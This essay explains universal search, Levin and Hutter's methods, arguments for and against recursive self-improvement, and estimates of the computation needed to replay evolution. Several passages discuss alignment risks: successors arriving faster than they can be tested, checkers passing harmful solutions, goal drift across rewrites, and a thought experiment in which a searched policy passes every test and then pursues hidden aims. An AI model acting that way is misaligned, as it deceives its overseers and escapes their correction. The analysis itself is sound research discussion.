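# Universal problem solvers that rewrite their own algorithms, and whether this would speed up cognitive progress

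## Universal problem solvers and the argument for self-rewriting

A universal problem solver is a system that, given enough time and memory, finds a solution to any problem that comes with a checker, a procedure that tests whether a proposed solution is correct or scores how good it is. Leonid Levin published a design for such a solver in 1973. His method, universal search, runs all possible programs in parallel, giving more time to shorter ones, until one produces an answer that passes the checker.

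A universal problem solver's own algorithms are solutions to the problem of how to solve problems quickly, so it could in principle search for better algorithms and replace its own with them. Self-rewriting means that a system replaces part of the program it uses to search, learn or decide. It becomes recursive self-improvement if the improved system is also better at making the next improvement. Some AI safety researchers expect this process to speed up, leaving people less and less time to notice and correct a mistake before the next version arrives. Others expect it to stall after a few rounds.

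### Searching with a checker

Suppose a programmer wants a program that sorts lists of numbers but doesn't know how to write one. She can still write a checker that runs a candidate program on twenty jumbled lists and confirms that each output is in ascending order and contains the same numbers as the input. The checker takes only a few lines of code and requires no knowledge of sorting methods. She then has a computer generate every possible program, shortest first, and test each one with the checker. Nearly all of them crash or give wrong output. Some never stop, so the computer has to alternate between candidates, running each for a few steps at a time. Eventually a program passes, because sorting programs exist and the computer tries every program.

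The search needs no insight because, for many problems, checking an answer is far easier than finding one. Multiplying two numbers confirms that they are factors of a third, but finding those factors may take an enormous amount of work. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes the general form of such problems as finding an input that produces a given output of an easily computed function. Levin recalls noticing that one algorithm would work for every search problem, since they all translate into a single tiling puzzle.

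The search also returns whatever passes the checker, which may not be what the programmer wanted. If her checker used only two short lists, the search might find a program that merely stores the two answers before it finds one that sorts. With twenty long lists, a program that stores the answers is longer than one that sorts, so the search finds the sorting program first. But the checker would still pass a program that sorts correctly and then deletes a file, because it looks only at the output. Chedid's version of the method is stricter and stops only at a program with a proof that its solution is correct, though the proof covers only correctness.

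### Three meanings of "universal"

In the theory of computation, a machine is universal if it can run any program, and can therefore compute anything that any computer can. An ordinary laptop is universal in this sense if we ignore its memory limits. This is true even when it has no software on it, although it can't solve any problems in that state.

A universal problem solver does without the programmer. It needs only a checker, and time.

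John Storrs Hall's *Self-improving AI* (2007) describes a level of capability at which a program can improve itself without limit, and distinguishes it from both computational universality and human-level ability. People might build a machine as clever as themselves, and that machine might build another like it, without any machine in the chain becoming cleverer than the people who started it. Hall weighs arguments on both sides and concludes that unlimited self-improvement is possible, but he treats this as a claim that needs its own support.

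The claim about self-rewriting needs its own support, because neither of the other senses provides any. The laptop is an easy case, and universal search is a more interesting one. It runs the same loop on its thousandth problem as on its first, and keeps nothing from the 999 before. Chedid ends his paper with a complaint made in 1985 by Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory behind the method, that machines that start from scratch on every problem will not match people, who build on what they have already worked out. So a system could eventually solve every checkable problem without ever getting better at solving them. Someone could set it the problem of finding a better search procedure, but a person or another piece of machinery would have to install the answer.

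A universal problem solver already reaches every checkable solution, so rewriting itself cannot add to the problems it will eventually solve. It can only save time and memory. *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sketches a proof that deliberate self-improvement is impossible. If a program that cannot solve a certain problem rewrites itself and then solves it, the rewriting was part of its way of solving the problem, so it could solve it all along. This seems right about what a program can eventually do, but it doesn't address speed. If a rewrite cuts the time a program needs from a billion years to an afternoon, the program has improved in the way most people care about.

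The 2026 survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* supports the same conclusion with a formal result. Under its modelling assumptions, a system cannot leave the computational layer in which it started through any finite amount of internal revision. It would need something like an oracle, roughly a source of answers that its own kind of program could not compute. If that is correct, the argument for self-rewriting has to be about speed.

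### The argument in four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. A universal problem solver eventually reaches any solution that a checker can recognise.
2. Better algorithms for the solver are solutions of that kind.
3. The solver can install them.
4. The improved solver finds the next improvement sooner.

If the fourth premise holds not just once but round after round, progress accelerates.

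The best-known version of the argument is older than universal search. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. He added that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Good's reasoning supports the claim that a better machine could follow the first, though he thought the explosion itself was beyond question. How much better the next machine would be, and how soon it would arrive, depends on the fourth premise, which Good takes for granted.

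The first premise is a theorem, assuming that a program that solves the problem exists and finishes in finite time, that the checker recognises its answer, and that the search has as much time and memory as it needs. Chedid gives the proof and a bound on the running time, but the bound includes a constant factor large enough to rule out most practical use.

The second premise looks true by definition, and for narrow purposes it is true. A checker can test whether a new program sorts a thousand given lists in fewer steps than the present one. Testing whether it is a better problem solver is much harder, and Yampolskiy collects reasons why. If one version plays better chess and another plays better poker, it is unclear which is the improvement. Nobody knows how to test for intelligence well above the tester's own. Rice's theorem, a standard result in computer science, rules out any single procedure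 that decides, for every program, whether its behaviour has some given non-trivial property. Engineers get round this by replacing "better" with something measurable, such as a score on a set of problems or a proof about a particular program. The second premise then holds for the substitute, but it takes evidence to show whether the substitute tracks what they wanted.

The third is a matter of engineering. Programs are stored in memory as data, so a program can overwrite its own code. As Yampolskiy notes, virus writers have long used self-modifying code to hide from detection software, without improving the underlying algorithm. The argument doesn't strictly need a program that edits itself, as long as the gains from one cycle feed into the next. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a loop that runs through people, AI agents, automated evaluators and computing infrastructure.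 In such a loop, "the solver" is the whole arrangement, and installing an improvement may mean training and releasing a new model.

The remaining premise, the fourth, is empirical, and the whole claim about speed depends on it. Yampolskiy gives an example in which it fails. An optimising compiler translates other programs into a form that runs faster, and because it is a program too, it can process its own source code. He supposes that the first pass makes the compiler 20% faster, the second makes it 3% faster, and after a few more passes there is no further gain. The compiler does find and install improvements to itself, but the faster version applies the same optimisations as the slower one, so eventually there are none left to apply.

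But a system can get better at a task without getting better at improving itself. According to *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky defined recursive self-improvement as an expansion of a system's capacity to improve, not only of its performance on tasks. Suppose the programmer's solver installs an excellent new sorting routine. If sorting takes 1% of the time it spends searching for new algorithms, even an instantaneous sort would make the search only about 1% faster. The philosopher David Chalmers argues by induction that slightly better successors eventually add up to superintelligence, but his argument assumes what he calls the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design the next system. In Yampolskiy's account of that work, Chalmers also says this assumption could fail if the abilities that designers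 know how to raise have little to do with designing software.

*From Grind to Grasp* (2026) states the premise more exactly. A system has positive recursive gain if the successor it helps build needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or gets a bigger improvement from the same resources and information. By the paper's criterion, recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue across a sequence of systems, so a single gain is not enough.

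"Sooner" is also ambiguous between less work and less calendar time. Suppose the next improvement takes twice as much work as the last, but four times as many copies of the solver share it. If they divide the work perfectly, the improvement arrives in half the time. *From Grind to Grasp* cites economists who found a similar pattern across a range of industries, with research effort rising and research productivity falling. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) accordingly separates three quantities in its growth model: the gain that feeds back into research, the growing difficulty of further improvements, and the delay before an improvement returns as better research.

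None of this settles whether the fourth premise is true of any real system. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) says that weak improvement loops that still involve people are arguably already running, but acknowledges that researchers understand their dynamics poorly.

### Faster hardware, more knowledge, better algorithms

An improvement can arrive sooner for reasons other than a better solver, such as faster hardware. Hall considered a human-level AI that never improved itself while the computing power available for a given price kept growing at the long-running rate known as Moore's law. After ten years, the same software on hardware of the same cost would run 1,000 times as fast. It could take a college course, homework included, in ten minutes. It would be hard not to call this superhuman, but a slower copy could learn everything it learned, given enough time. Yampolskiy makes a similar distinction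 between a system that engineers a faster type of memory, which may have become better at improving itself, and one that only buys more memory, which has not.

Stored knowledge can speed up a search without changing the search procedure. To avoid starting from scratch on each problem, Solomonoff proposed storing earlier solutions, so that a new program could consist largely of references to them. If the solver has already stored a routine that swaps two numbers, a sorting program can call it with a brief reference instead of spelling it out. This makes the program shorter, so a search that favours short programs reaches it much earlier.

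A better algorithm solves the same problem by a different method, which can take far fewer steps. Sorting a million numbers by comparing each with every other takes on the order of a trillion comparisons. A method that sorts small groups and repeatedly merges them needs about 20 million, some 50,000 times fewer, and the advantage grows with the length of the list. A faster processor speeds up both methods by the same factor, whatever the length.

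In practice, people confuse these. A laboratory that doubles its number of processors may well get its next improvement sooner, but that is not evidence that its system has become better at finding improvements.

### Why a speed-up worries alignment researchers

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals that their designers intend, and part of that work is testing. In a hypothetical case, thoroughly testing a new version takes six weeks. The first successor arrives after a year, and each later interval is half as long as the one before: 26 weeks, 13, six and a half, then just over three. The fifth interval is too short for the test, so the operators must either hold the system back or let a version that hasn't been fully tested produce the next one. They face this choice whether the intervals shrink because of better algorithms or extra processors. If they hold each version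 back, testing becomes part of the delay between versions, which then can't fall below six weeks.

Hall knew this worry from Vernor Vinge and Nick Bostrom, who had warned that a machine might improve itself too quickly for humans to guide it. In 2007 he saw little cause for alarm. He estimated that only about ten supercomputers could then run a human-level AI, and he expected early software to be slow and full of bugs. He also expected the first human-level AIs to be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers. That forecast now looks wrong, since *From AGI to ASI* gives faster coding as an example of how today's systems already speed up AI research. His remaining reason holds up better. He argued that unlimited feedback needs a whole community of machines at the level of research scientists, which would make any take-off slower than a single machine's rewriting might suggest, though not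 necessarily slow enough to test.

The other worry is that the system's goals may change from one version to the next. A checker that scores performance will pass a successor with a higher score whatever else has changed, just as the sorting checker passes the program that deletes a file. Yampolskiy points out that a proof of safety applies only to the code it was written for, so every rewrite needs a new proof. He suspects that slightly modified code is easier to prove safe again than wholly new code. That would help least in the most worrying case, a system that replaces most of its code from one generation to the next, which he thinks possible under recursive self-improvement. He also worries about small bugs that don't harm performance. They are hard to detect and may accumulate until the system misjudges the quality of its own successors.

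One response is to prevent the system from rewriting some of its parts, such as its encoded goals or the module that verifies new versions. Yampolskiy leaves open whether a self-improving system needs such parts, and whether people could pause the process once it had begun.

When a system is said to improve itself, it matters what it rewrote, because swapping one stored routine for another is a much smaller change than replacing the search procedure. What stayed fixed matters as much. A checker, processor or underlying model that the system cannot change limits how far rewriting can go, but people can also examine that part once and keep relying on it. It also matters whether later improvements came faster than earlier ones and, if so, whether they took less work or only fewer days.

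## Universal search: trying every program

In *Universal Sequential Search Problems* (1973), Levin mainly showed that if any search problem with quickly checkable answers is hard, then six well-known ones are hard too. The part relevant to building a problem solver is a one-sentence theorem near the end: for every such problem, some algorithm solves it in the best possible time, up to a constant factor and an added term that depends on the length of the input. Levin left out the algorithm and explained the idea only in later work. In *A Survey of Russian Approaches to Perebor (Brute-Force Search) Algorithms*, Trakhtenbrot (1984) recalls that his colleagues in Novosibirsk heard Levin lecture in 1972 but never learned what the algorithm was, so Sazonov later published one of his own.

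Soviet mathematicians had argued since the 1950s about whether some problems have no better method than brute-force search, or *perebor* in Russian. Oddly, the optimal algorithm in Levin's theorem is itself a brute-force search that just tries the candidates in a better order.

### Dividing the time

*Algorithmic Information Theory*, a short non-technical guide, explains the idea with two algorithms. If a programmer doesn't know which one will solve her problem faster, she can run both at half speed and stop when either finishes. This takes at most twice as long as running the faster algorithm alone. Universal search applies the same idea to every possible program.

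With infinitely many programs, the shares can't be equal. Levin's rule gives a program of L bits a fraction 1/2^L of the time, so a 3-bit program gets an eighth and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. There are eight possible strings of 3 bits, and if all eight were programs, they would leave no time for programs of other lengths. The programming language therefore has to ensure that no program is the beginning of a longer one, which keeps the sum of all the shares to at most one.

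*The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes how an ordinary computer can approximate these shares by working in phases, each with twice the budget of the one before. In phase 10 the budget is 2^10 (1,024) steps, so a 3-bit program runs for 128 steps and a 10-bit program for one. Longer programs don't run until later phases. In phase 11 every program from phase 10 starts again with twice as many steps. Whenever a program stops and gives an output, the checker tests it, and the search ends with the first output that passes.

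This schedule limits the total time. Suppose that some program of L bits solves the problem in T steps, including the time to check its answer. It finishes in the first phase that gives it at least T steps, which is the first phase with a budget of at least 2^L × T. Because budgets double, that phase has a budget of less than 2 × 2^L × T, and all the earlier phases together use less than that phase does. The whole search therefore takes fewer than 4 × 2^L × T steps. If the computer could run all the programs truly in parallel and never restart them, the factor of 4 would disappear. Either way, the total is at most about 2^L × T.

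This holds for every program that solves the problem, including the one with the lowest value of 2^L × T, even if nobody knows which program that is.

Trakhtenbrot points out that Levin claimed optimality only for inputs that have a solution. If there is no solution, the basic method runs forever, and an observer can't tell whether it will never finish or just needs another hour. The method also needs a fast checker. Hutter's example is multiplying two large square matrices, or tables of numbers. As far as he knew, checking a product took about as long as computing it, so a search that checks an enormous number of wrong products would be far slower than multiplying the matrices directly.

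### What a bit costs

A computer that runs a billion steps a second can run a 1,000-step program in a millionth of a second. If that is the best program for a problem and it is 20 bits long, the bound on the search is 2^20 × 1,000 steps, or just over a billion, so the search takes about a second. Each additional bit in the program's length doubles the search time.

| Length of the best program | Time to find it |
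|---|---|
| 20 bits | 1 second |
| 30 bits | 18 minutes |
| 40 bits | 13 days |
| 50 bits | 36 years |
| 60 bits | 36,500 years |

Sixty bits is less than eight characters of ordinary text. The program still finishes in a millionth of a second, and the search runs other programs for the rest of the 36,500 years.

Faster hardware provides limited help. By Hall's figures, ten years of Moore's law make a computer 1,000 times as fast, which lets it search programs about 10 bits longer in the same time. The 60-bit search would still take more than 36 years.

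Prior knowledge can save much more time. If a programmer who knows something about the problem chooses a language in which the same program takes 40 bits instead of 60, the search takes about 13 days. Without that knowledge, searching as quickly would require a computer a million times as fast. Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, describes such knowledge as a bias that assigns each program a probability. The search gives each program at most its probability times the total search time, so finding a program with a probability of one in a million takes about a million times as long as running it. Levin's rule is the special case in which every extra bit halves the probability. Schmidhuber's system, OOPS, also shifts the probabilities by reusing code that solved earlier tasks.

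Since the bound multiplies 2^L by T, a program that is one bit longer but twice as fast is equally good. A 20-bit program that takes a billion steps and a 40-bit program that takes 1,000 would each take about 13 days to find. *The program is still there* (2026) expresses this trade-off as Levin complexity, the length of a program plus the logarithm of its running time, minimised over all programs that produce a given output. The search takes about 2 to the power of this complexity, in steps. A universal search therefore looks for any program that is short and fast enough, and may find a slower, shorter program before a very fast, long one.

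Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studied whether the dependence on program length in several of Levin's results can be polynomial instead of exponential, which would avoid the doubling. If the factor were the square of the length, the search would find the 60-bit program in about four milliseconds. But *The program is still there* gives the exponential bound as the standard one for program search. Hutter notes that Levin search has nonetheless solved some rather difficult machine-learning problems "when handled with care".

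### Searching for proofs instead

Hutter found a way to make the exponential overhead less damaging. His method starts with a program that already solves the problem, however slowly, or with a formal specification of the answer. It then runs three processes in parallel.

The first process takes 10% of the time and writes out every possible proof in a formal logical system, in order of length. When it finds a proof that a program p always gives the same answer as the original and never exceeds a certain time bound, it adds p and the bound to a list. A second process uses another 10% to calculate the listed bounds for the given input. A third uses the remaining 80% to run the program with the lowest bound so far for one step, then from the beginning for two steps, then four, and so on. If a program with a lower bound appears, the next run uses that one.

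The restarts cost at most a factor of four, and running programs for only 80% of the time raises this to five. For any program p with a proof, the total time is at most

5 × (the time bound of p) + d × (the time needed to calculate that bound) + c,

where d and c depend on p but not on the input. For many practical problems the bound is quick to calculate, so the middle term hardly matters on large inputs. The constant c is the time it takes to reach the proof, and it grows exponentially with the proof's length. But a proof covers every input at once, so c stays the same however large the input is. Hutter adds that a modified version could remember how far it had got in the list of proofs, and would then pay this cost only on the first input.

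Hutter's method could speed up matrix multiplication, where Levin search is useless. The schoolbook method takes about 2n³ steps to multiply two tables with n rows and n columns. In 2002, nobody knew whether an algorithm existed that needed only about n² log n steps. If one exists, along with a proof that it is correct and that fast, Hutter's method will come within a factor of five of its speed on large enough tables, even if no mathematician ever discovers the algorithm.

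"Large enough" can mean extremely large, because the constant c is so big. By Hutter's formula, a proof of only 100 bits, about a dozen characters, would already put c above 10^32 steps, not counting the time to check each proof. That many steps would take about three million billion years at a billion steps a second. Proofs about real programs are much longer. Hutter calls his bounds on the constants "tremendous" and presents the result partly as a warning about mathematical notation that hides them. He could reduce the factor of five only to just over four. In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, Schmidhuber later gave the factor as just over one, but he also warned that the additive constant may be huge.

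### Better searchers among the candidates

If someone invents a better universal searcher, Levin's method already contains it. The new searcher is a program, so it is one of the candidates and gets a share of the time. Hutter uses this to compare two versions of the method. The simpler one gives the first program every second step, the next program every second step of those left over, and so on. The more refined version, which works in phases, is one of the programs on this list, so the simple version is slower by at most a constant factor. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, prove more generally that no universal solver can beat another by more than a constant factor that is the same for every problem.

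The second premise of the argument for self-rewriting, that the solver can reach better algorithms for itself, therefore holds in a strong form, because the solver runs its own possible replacements from the start. But a replacement 1,000 bits long gets only 1/2^1000 of the time, and that share never grows because the method keeps nothing from one problem to the next.

Hutter's method comes closer to self-rewriting, since it replaces the program it runs to answer the problem when it finds a better one. But the list of proofs, the calculation of bounds and the division of time into 10%, 10% and 80% never change, so finding one good replacement doesn't make the next one come sooner. Schmidhuber calls this kind of proof searcher "hardwired" and contrasts it with his Gödel machine, which looks for proofs about its own code, including the searcher.

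One might try giving Hutter's method a description of itself as the program to speed up, but the method cannot turn up on its own list. Hutter attributes this observation to Peter van Emde Boas. Hutter's argument that the method always gives right answers assumes that the proof system is consistent. A formal proof of the method's correctness inside that system would prove the system's consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem forbids. So a solver that accepts only programs with proofs in this system would reject Hutter's method, although the method works.

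Blum's speed-up theorem shows that some problems have no fastest algorithm, only an endless sequence of faster and longer ones. Hutter avoids this by ignoring programs without proofs. He shows that one of the remaining programs is both close to the shortest possible and as fast as any other, up to the factor of five and the other two terms, so looking for longer programs can save only constants.

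This limit still allows large gains from self-improvement, because for a program of fixed length and running time, the difference between 36,500 years and 13 days is only a constant.

### How much experience can save

Achille and Soatto ask how much a solver can reduce that constant by learning from past data. They assume every problem comes with a checker, so the only benefit of the data, like that of self-rewriting, is to save time.

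Achille and Soatto want a theory that covers large language models, which produce text one piece at a time and partly at random. The randomness makes running time hard to define. Suppose the task is to find an n-bit password by trial and error. One machine tries all 2^n possibilities in order. Another guesses the first k bits at random and tries every possibility for the rest, so a run takes only 2^(n−k) steps, but just one run in 2^k succeeds. The second machine looks faster if we count only the steps in the successful run, although both machines do the same brute-force search. Achille and Soatto therefore divide the number of steps in a successful run by the probability of that run, which gives 2^n for the second machine, whatever the value of k. They call the result "proper time". For a program that involves no chance, it equals the running time.

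With this measure they prove a version of Levin's bound that covers language models. They don't conclude that a language model is an optimal solver by itself, because a single line of reasoning may never end, and sampling one after another until something works can take infinite time on average. The model needs a surrounding procedure that keeps several lines of reasoning open and divides time between them, much as Levin's method does with programs.

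Training can make the right line of reasoning more probable, and each doubling of its probability halves the search time. Equivalently, each bit that past data removes from the description of the solution makes the search twice as fast. The number of bits removed is the algorithmic information that the data and the solution share, and it equals the base-2 logarithm of the best possible speed-up. If they share 20 bits, the search can be about a million times as fast, as in the 60-bit search that came down to 13 days. According to the paper, the theorem follows by simple algebra once proper time is defined.

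Their examples are close to Solomonoff's idea of storing earlier solutions. Mathematicians do something similar when they turn a frequent sequence of steps into a named theorem, which they are then more likely to try on later problems. Ten bits of relevant advice in a prompt can make a search about 1,000 times as fast.

A solver can also reduce T, the running time of the solution. A language model that knows the right algorithm for a calculation may still have to write out the steps one by one. It could instead call a dedicated tool, or learn to do the whole calculation in one step. Achille and Soatto expect solvers under pressure to be fast to accumulate many such shortcuts, which take up more memory and leave more to verify.

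A further theorem limits how much data can help. Suppose one source produces both the past data and the new task in independent draws. The data then carry information about the new solution only through the source, so they can't supply more information than a complete description of the source contains. The logarithm of the speed-up is therefore at most the source's Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that describes it. If 20 bits describe the source, learning can make the search at most about a million times as fast, however much data there is.

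A solver soon learns all there is to know about a simple source and then stops getting faster, which reverses the common intuition that simple worlds are the easiest to learn from. One extreme case is data drawn from the distribution that Solomonoff used to favour simple explanations. There is almost nothing to learn from such data, because the distribution takes only a few lines to define.

In practice the limit may matter little. A source with a description of 1,000 bits, about 125 characters, allows a speed-up of 2^1000, far more than anyone could use. Human writing seems to have no fixed limit. According to an empirical pattern called Hilberg's law, the information shared by two adjacent stretches of text grows roughly as the 0.8 power of their length. Achille and Soatto assume a generalised form of this law and derive from it how the speed-up grows with training data. For a solution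 10,000 tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), they estimate that about 100,000 training tokens would be enough. They admit that this is clearly too low for a model trained from scratch, partly because a fact has to appear several times in the training data before the model can identify it as useful.

These theorems describe what the best possible learner could gain, and an actual training method may gain much less. They also depend on the checker, a setting Achille and Soatto call "admittedly narrow", since in most real problems the solver must also learn from data what counts as a good answer. A system that rewrites itself must learn this too whenever its designers have no exact test for "better".

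### Solving problems without learning

A solver with enough computing power to solve everything by brute force does not need to learn. Achille and Soatto regard this as a danger in making models larger and giving them more time. A model trained only to get right answers, with no penalty for the time it takes, could in theory get a perfect score by learning universal search and nothing else. They call such a model a "savant". In chess, it could examine every line of play to the end.

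A solver with more time can succeed with less learning, as in the 60-bit example. With 13 days for each problem, the solver has to get about 20 bits from its past data. With 26 days it needs only 19, and with 36,500 years it needs none. Its score is perfect in all three cases, regardless of how much it has learned. A plot of accuracy against model size is therefore poor evidence that a system is becoming a better problem solver, unless the plot also shows how much time or computation each answer took. Achille and Soatto would measure success per unit of time or computation, and subtract a penalty for time from the reward in training. Many current reasoning models already have a penalty of this kind, usually to save money.

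The warning is theoretical, and the curve illustrating it, in which learned information rises and then falls as models grow, is a simplified sketch of the expected pattern, not a measurement. The computation needed for brute force doubles so quickly that no real model could get far on hard problems with universal search alone. A milder version of the problem seems more plausible, in which a laboratory's system scores higher each year partly because it tries more candidates.

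### The objection from Kolmogorov complexity

Some critics argue, also from the theory of description length, that self-improvement is impossible. A program that runs without outside input can't produce anything of much greater Kolmogorov complexity than itself, because the program is already a description of whatever it produces. If the successor is whatever exists after a billion steps, the description must also include the number of steps, but that takes only about 30 bits. So a program can write a successor that looks far more complicated than itself, but whose Kolmogorov complexity is barely greater. The critics conclude that if greater intelligence requires greater complexity, no program can build a successor more intelligent than itself.

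The mathematics is right, but Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. AlphaZero, a program from the AI company DeepMind, learned to play Go by playing against itself. A copy that has played 10^20 games contains a vast quantity of numbers that it adjusted during those games, but anyone with the source code could describe them by giving the code, the starting point of its random-number generator and the number of games. The description of a copy that has played one game would be only a few characters shorter. The two copies therefore have nearly the same Kolmogorov complexity, but the second would need a great deal more computation before it was a strong opponent.

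Levin complexity does reflect the difference, because it adds the logarithm of the running time to the program's length. If there is no quicker way to produce the second copy, its 10^20 games add about 66 bits. In a universal search, those 66 bits would multiply the search time by about 10^20. Storing the trained player avoids that extra search time later.

Yampolskiy's proof against self-improvement has the same weakness. In both arguments, whatever a system would eventually produce counts as something it has from the start. By that standard, a student who knows the axioms of arithmetic already knows every theorem that follows from them.

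The objection is stronger for facts about the world. If someone flips a coin and hides it, no program can find out the result by building a cleverer successor. A system that needs new facts has to collect them, however often it has rewritten its code. Some checkers depend on such facts. If the only test of a new drug is a year-long trial, better code may suggest better drugs, but it can't shorten the trial. When the checker is itself a program, as in Levin's method, the problem and the checker already determine which answers are right, and the solver needs only time to find one.

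## Re-running the history that produced a solver

Evolution produced human brains without a designer, and people then worked out how to build computers and learning algorithms. Both took a finite number of steps. A large enough search could in principle repeat those steps, so a universal problem solver might discover how to build a solver by re-running the history that produced one.

This claim has two versions, which differ enormously in how much computation they need. In the first, a program repeats the whole process, for example by simulating evolution or a civilisation from an early state and waiting for a solver to emerge. In the second, it searches only for the ideas that the process produced. Researchers took decades to arrive at the standard way of training neural networks, but the method fits into about a dozen lines of code, and a search for those lines doesn't need to simulate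 the researchers. A program that simulates a history may be shorter than one that contains the idea itself, but far slower.

### A search that finds a civilisation

A thought experiment from AI alignment research concerns the first version. Engineers collect tasks that they think only a generally intelligent system could do well, such as a range of games and machine-learning problems. They search for a short program that reads a large amount of internet text and produces a policy (a rule for choosing actions) that scores well on these tasks. They then use the policy for quite different work in the real world.

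The search might return a program that simulates a universe with simple laws and some random events, and places a terminal somewhere in it through which signals can pass in and out. If nothing ever uses the terminal, the program reruns the simulation with different random events. If something does, the program sends in the internet text and treats whatever comes back as the policy.

This program can be short because it contains only some physics and a loop, with no description of intelligence. With enough runs, a civilisation appears in one of them, and whoever uses the terminal is probably a member of some civilisation. From the internet text, its scientists could work out that someone outside is testing them and how that person will use their answer. They could send back a policy that does well on every test and then serves the civilisation's aims once the engineers rely on it. The engineers'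 checker measures only scores, so it would pass this policy. The argument puts the probability of this outcome at perhaps more than one in a billion, for a program the engineers never meant to look for, and doesn't need the outcome to be likely.

Earth is a real example of the same pattern. An outside observer searching for planets that send a rocket to their moon would have found Earth. The observer would also have found human beings, whose reasoning made the flight possible and who had their own purposes.

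One weak point is the assumption that the simulator is among the shortest programs that pass. Nobody knows whether a direct recipe for learning would be shorter. The search also has to favour short programs regardless of their running time, but Levin's method takes running time into account. How much this matters depends on how much computation it takes to simulate a history.

### The cost of repeating evolution

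Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated the computing power needed to repeat the evolution of nervous systems. They counted neurons, because testing a simulated animal would probably mean running its brain. The world has about 10^19 insects. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, about 100,000, they would have 10^24 in total, and allowing a factor of ten for all other animals brings this to 10^25. Humans add little to the total, since the people alive before farming had fewer than 10^18 neurons between them.

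The simulation has to cover a billion years of activity in these 10^25 neurons, somewhat longer than nervous systems have existed. To finish in one year, it must run a billion times faster than real time. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per simulated second, a realistic electrical model takes 1.2 million, and the most detailed models take up to 10,000 times more. Cruder models of whole groups of neurons could need only about one operation per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom estimate from these figures that the simulation would take 10^31 to 10^44 operations per second, sustained for a year. The upper figure follows from the inputs, but the lower one is harder to reconstruct, since one operation per neuron would give 10^34.

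The fastest supercomputer at the time reached 10^16. Shulman and Bostrom cite a tenfold gain every 6.7 years, and at that rate supercomputers would take about a century to reach even the bottom of the range.

A year has about 30 million seconds, so the range is equivalent to between 3 × 10^38 and 3 × 10^51 operations in total. The largest AI training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10^26 operations, according to outside estimates. A run a hundred times larger would still be about six billion times too small to reach the bottom of the range.

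Engineers wouldn't have to copy evolution exactly, though. Much of natural selection has nothing to do with intelligence, such as the contest between immune systems and parasites, and evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. A designed search could skip all this and test its creatures' intelligence on steadily harder tasks. Shulman and Bostrom found no good basis for estimating how much computation this would save, and say it might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude. Ten would bring the bottom of the range to within about 60 times the computation used in the 2025 training runs, and leave the top far out of reach. But the estimate covers only brains. Simulating bodies and a physically realistic world would take far more computation, although Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would look much like nature.

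Under Levin complexity, the 3 × 10^38 steps needed to simulate the civilisation add about 128 bits to the simulator's length, while a direct learning program that ran for 10^15 steps would add about 50. The direct program could therefore be about 78 bits longer than the simulator and still come first, but 78 bits is only about ten characters. A program that simulated physics at the most fundamental level would have a much larger penalty. Nobody could run such a search, since finding even a 100-bit simulator would take about 2^100 times as long as running it.

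### What our own existence proves

The estimate assumes that one run of evolution is enough to produce intelligence. It was enough on Earth, but every civilisation that evolved will find that evolution succeeded on its planet, however unlikely that was. Shulman and Bostrom describe an extreme case in which intelligence appears on only one in 10^1000 planets with life. Intelligent beings on such a planet would still observe, as we do, that evolution had produced them.

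How much we can infer from our existence depends on an unsettled question about how observers should reason. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads or a thousand if it lands tails, each in their own numbered room. You are one of these people, and you learn that your room is one of the first ten. Under the self-sampling assumption, you should reason as if you were chosen at random from the people who exist. All of them are in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1% are if it landed tails, so heads is 100 times as likely as tails. Under the self-indication assumption, you should also count your existence as evidence that there are many people. That makes tails 100 times as likely as heads before you learn your room number, so the two effects cancel out and heads and tails are equally likely.

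Under the first principle, our existence is no evidence about whether intelligence is easy or hard to evolve, because all observers come from planets where it evolved. Under the second, our existence strongly favours "easy", by a factor of up to 10^1000, because more observers like us would exist if intelligence evolved easily. Even then, intelligence could evolve some orders of magnitude less often than once per solar system. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledge that many people will object to drawing such a strong empirical conclusion from almost no evidence.

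Evidence from outside our own line of descent avoids the problem. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system, yet octopuses have memory and use tools. A crow named Betty bent a wire into a hook to fetch a bucket of food. Our existence doesn't guarantee that octopuses or crows would evolve, so they are some evidence that evolution can produce such abilities without extraordinary luck. But humans, octopuses and crows all inherited a nervous system from the same ancestor, and Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once. There is also no second example of human-level intelligence.

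A search can produce again what a search once produced, but this puts no upper limit on the computation needed. If intelligence appears on one suitable planet in a million, repeating the history means simulating about a million planets.

### Evolving learning algorithms from empty programs

The second version takes little enough computation to try. In *AutoML-Zero*, Real, Liang and colleagues (2020) searched for complete machine-learning algorithms, written as programs with three parts. Setup prepares a small memory, Predict produces an answer for an example, and Learn adjusts the memory using the right answer. Each instruction performs one of 65 operations typically taught by the end of high school. They left out derivatives and every concept from machine learning.

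The search begins with a population of empty programs. In each cycle it takes a few at random, copies the one that scores best, makes a random change to the copy and discards the oldest program. A program's score is its accuracy on examples it hasn't learned from.

Good programs are extremely rare. For one of the simplest tasks, fitting a linear relationship, random search found one acceptable algorithm in ten million, even though Real and colleagues had fixed the length of the programs to that of a known solution. Evolutionary search was five times as efficient on this task, and its advantage grew on harder ones. Random search found no acceptable algorithms for nonlinear data.

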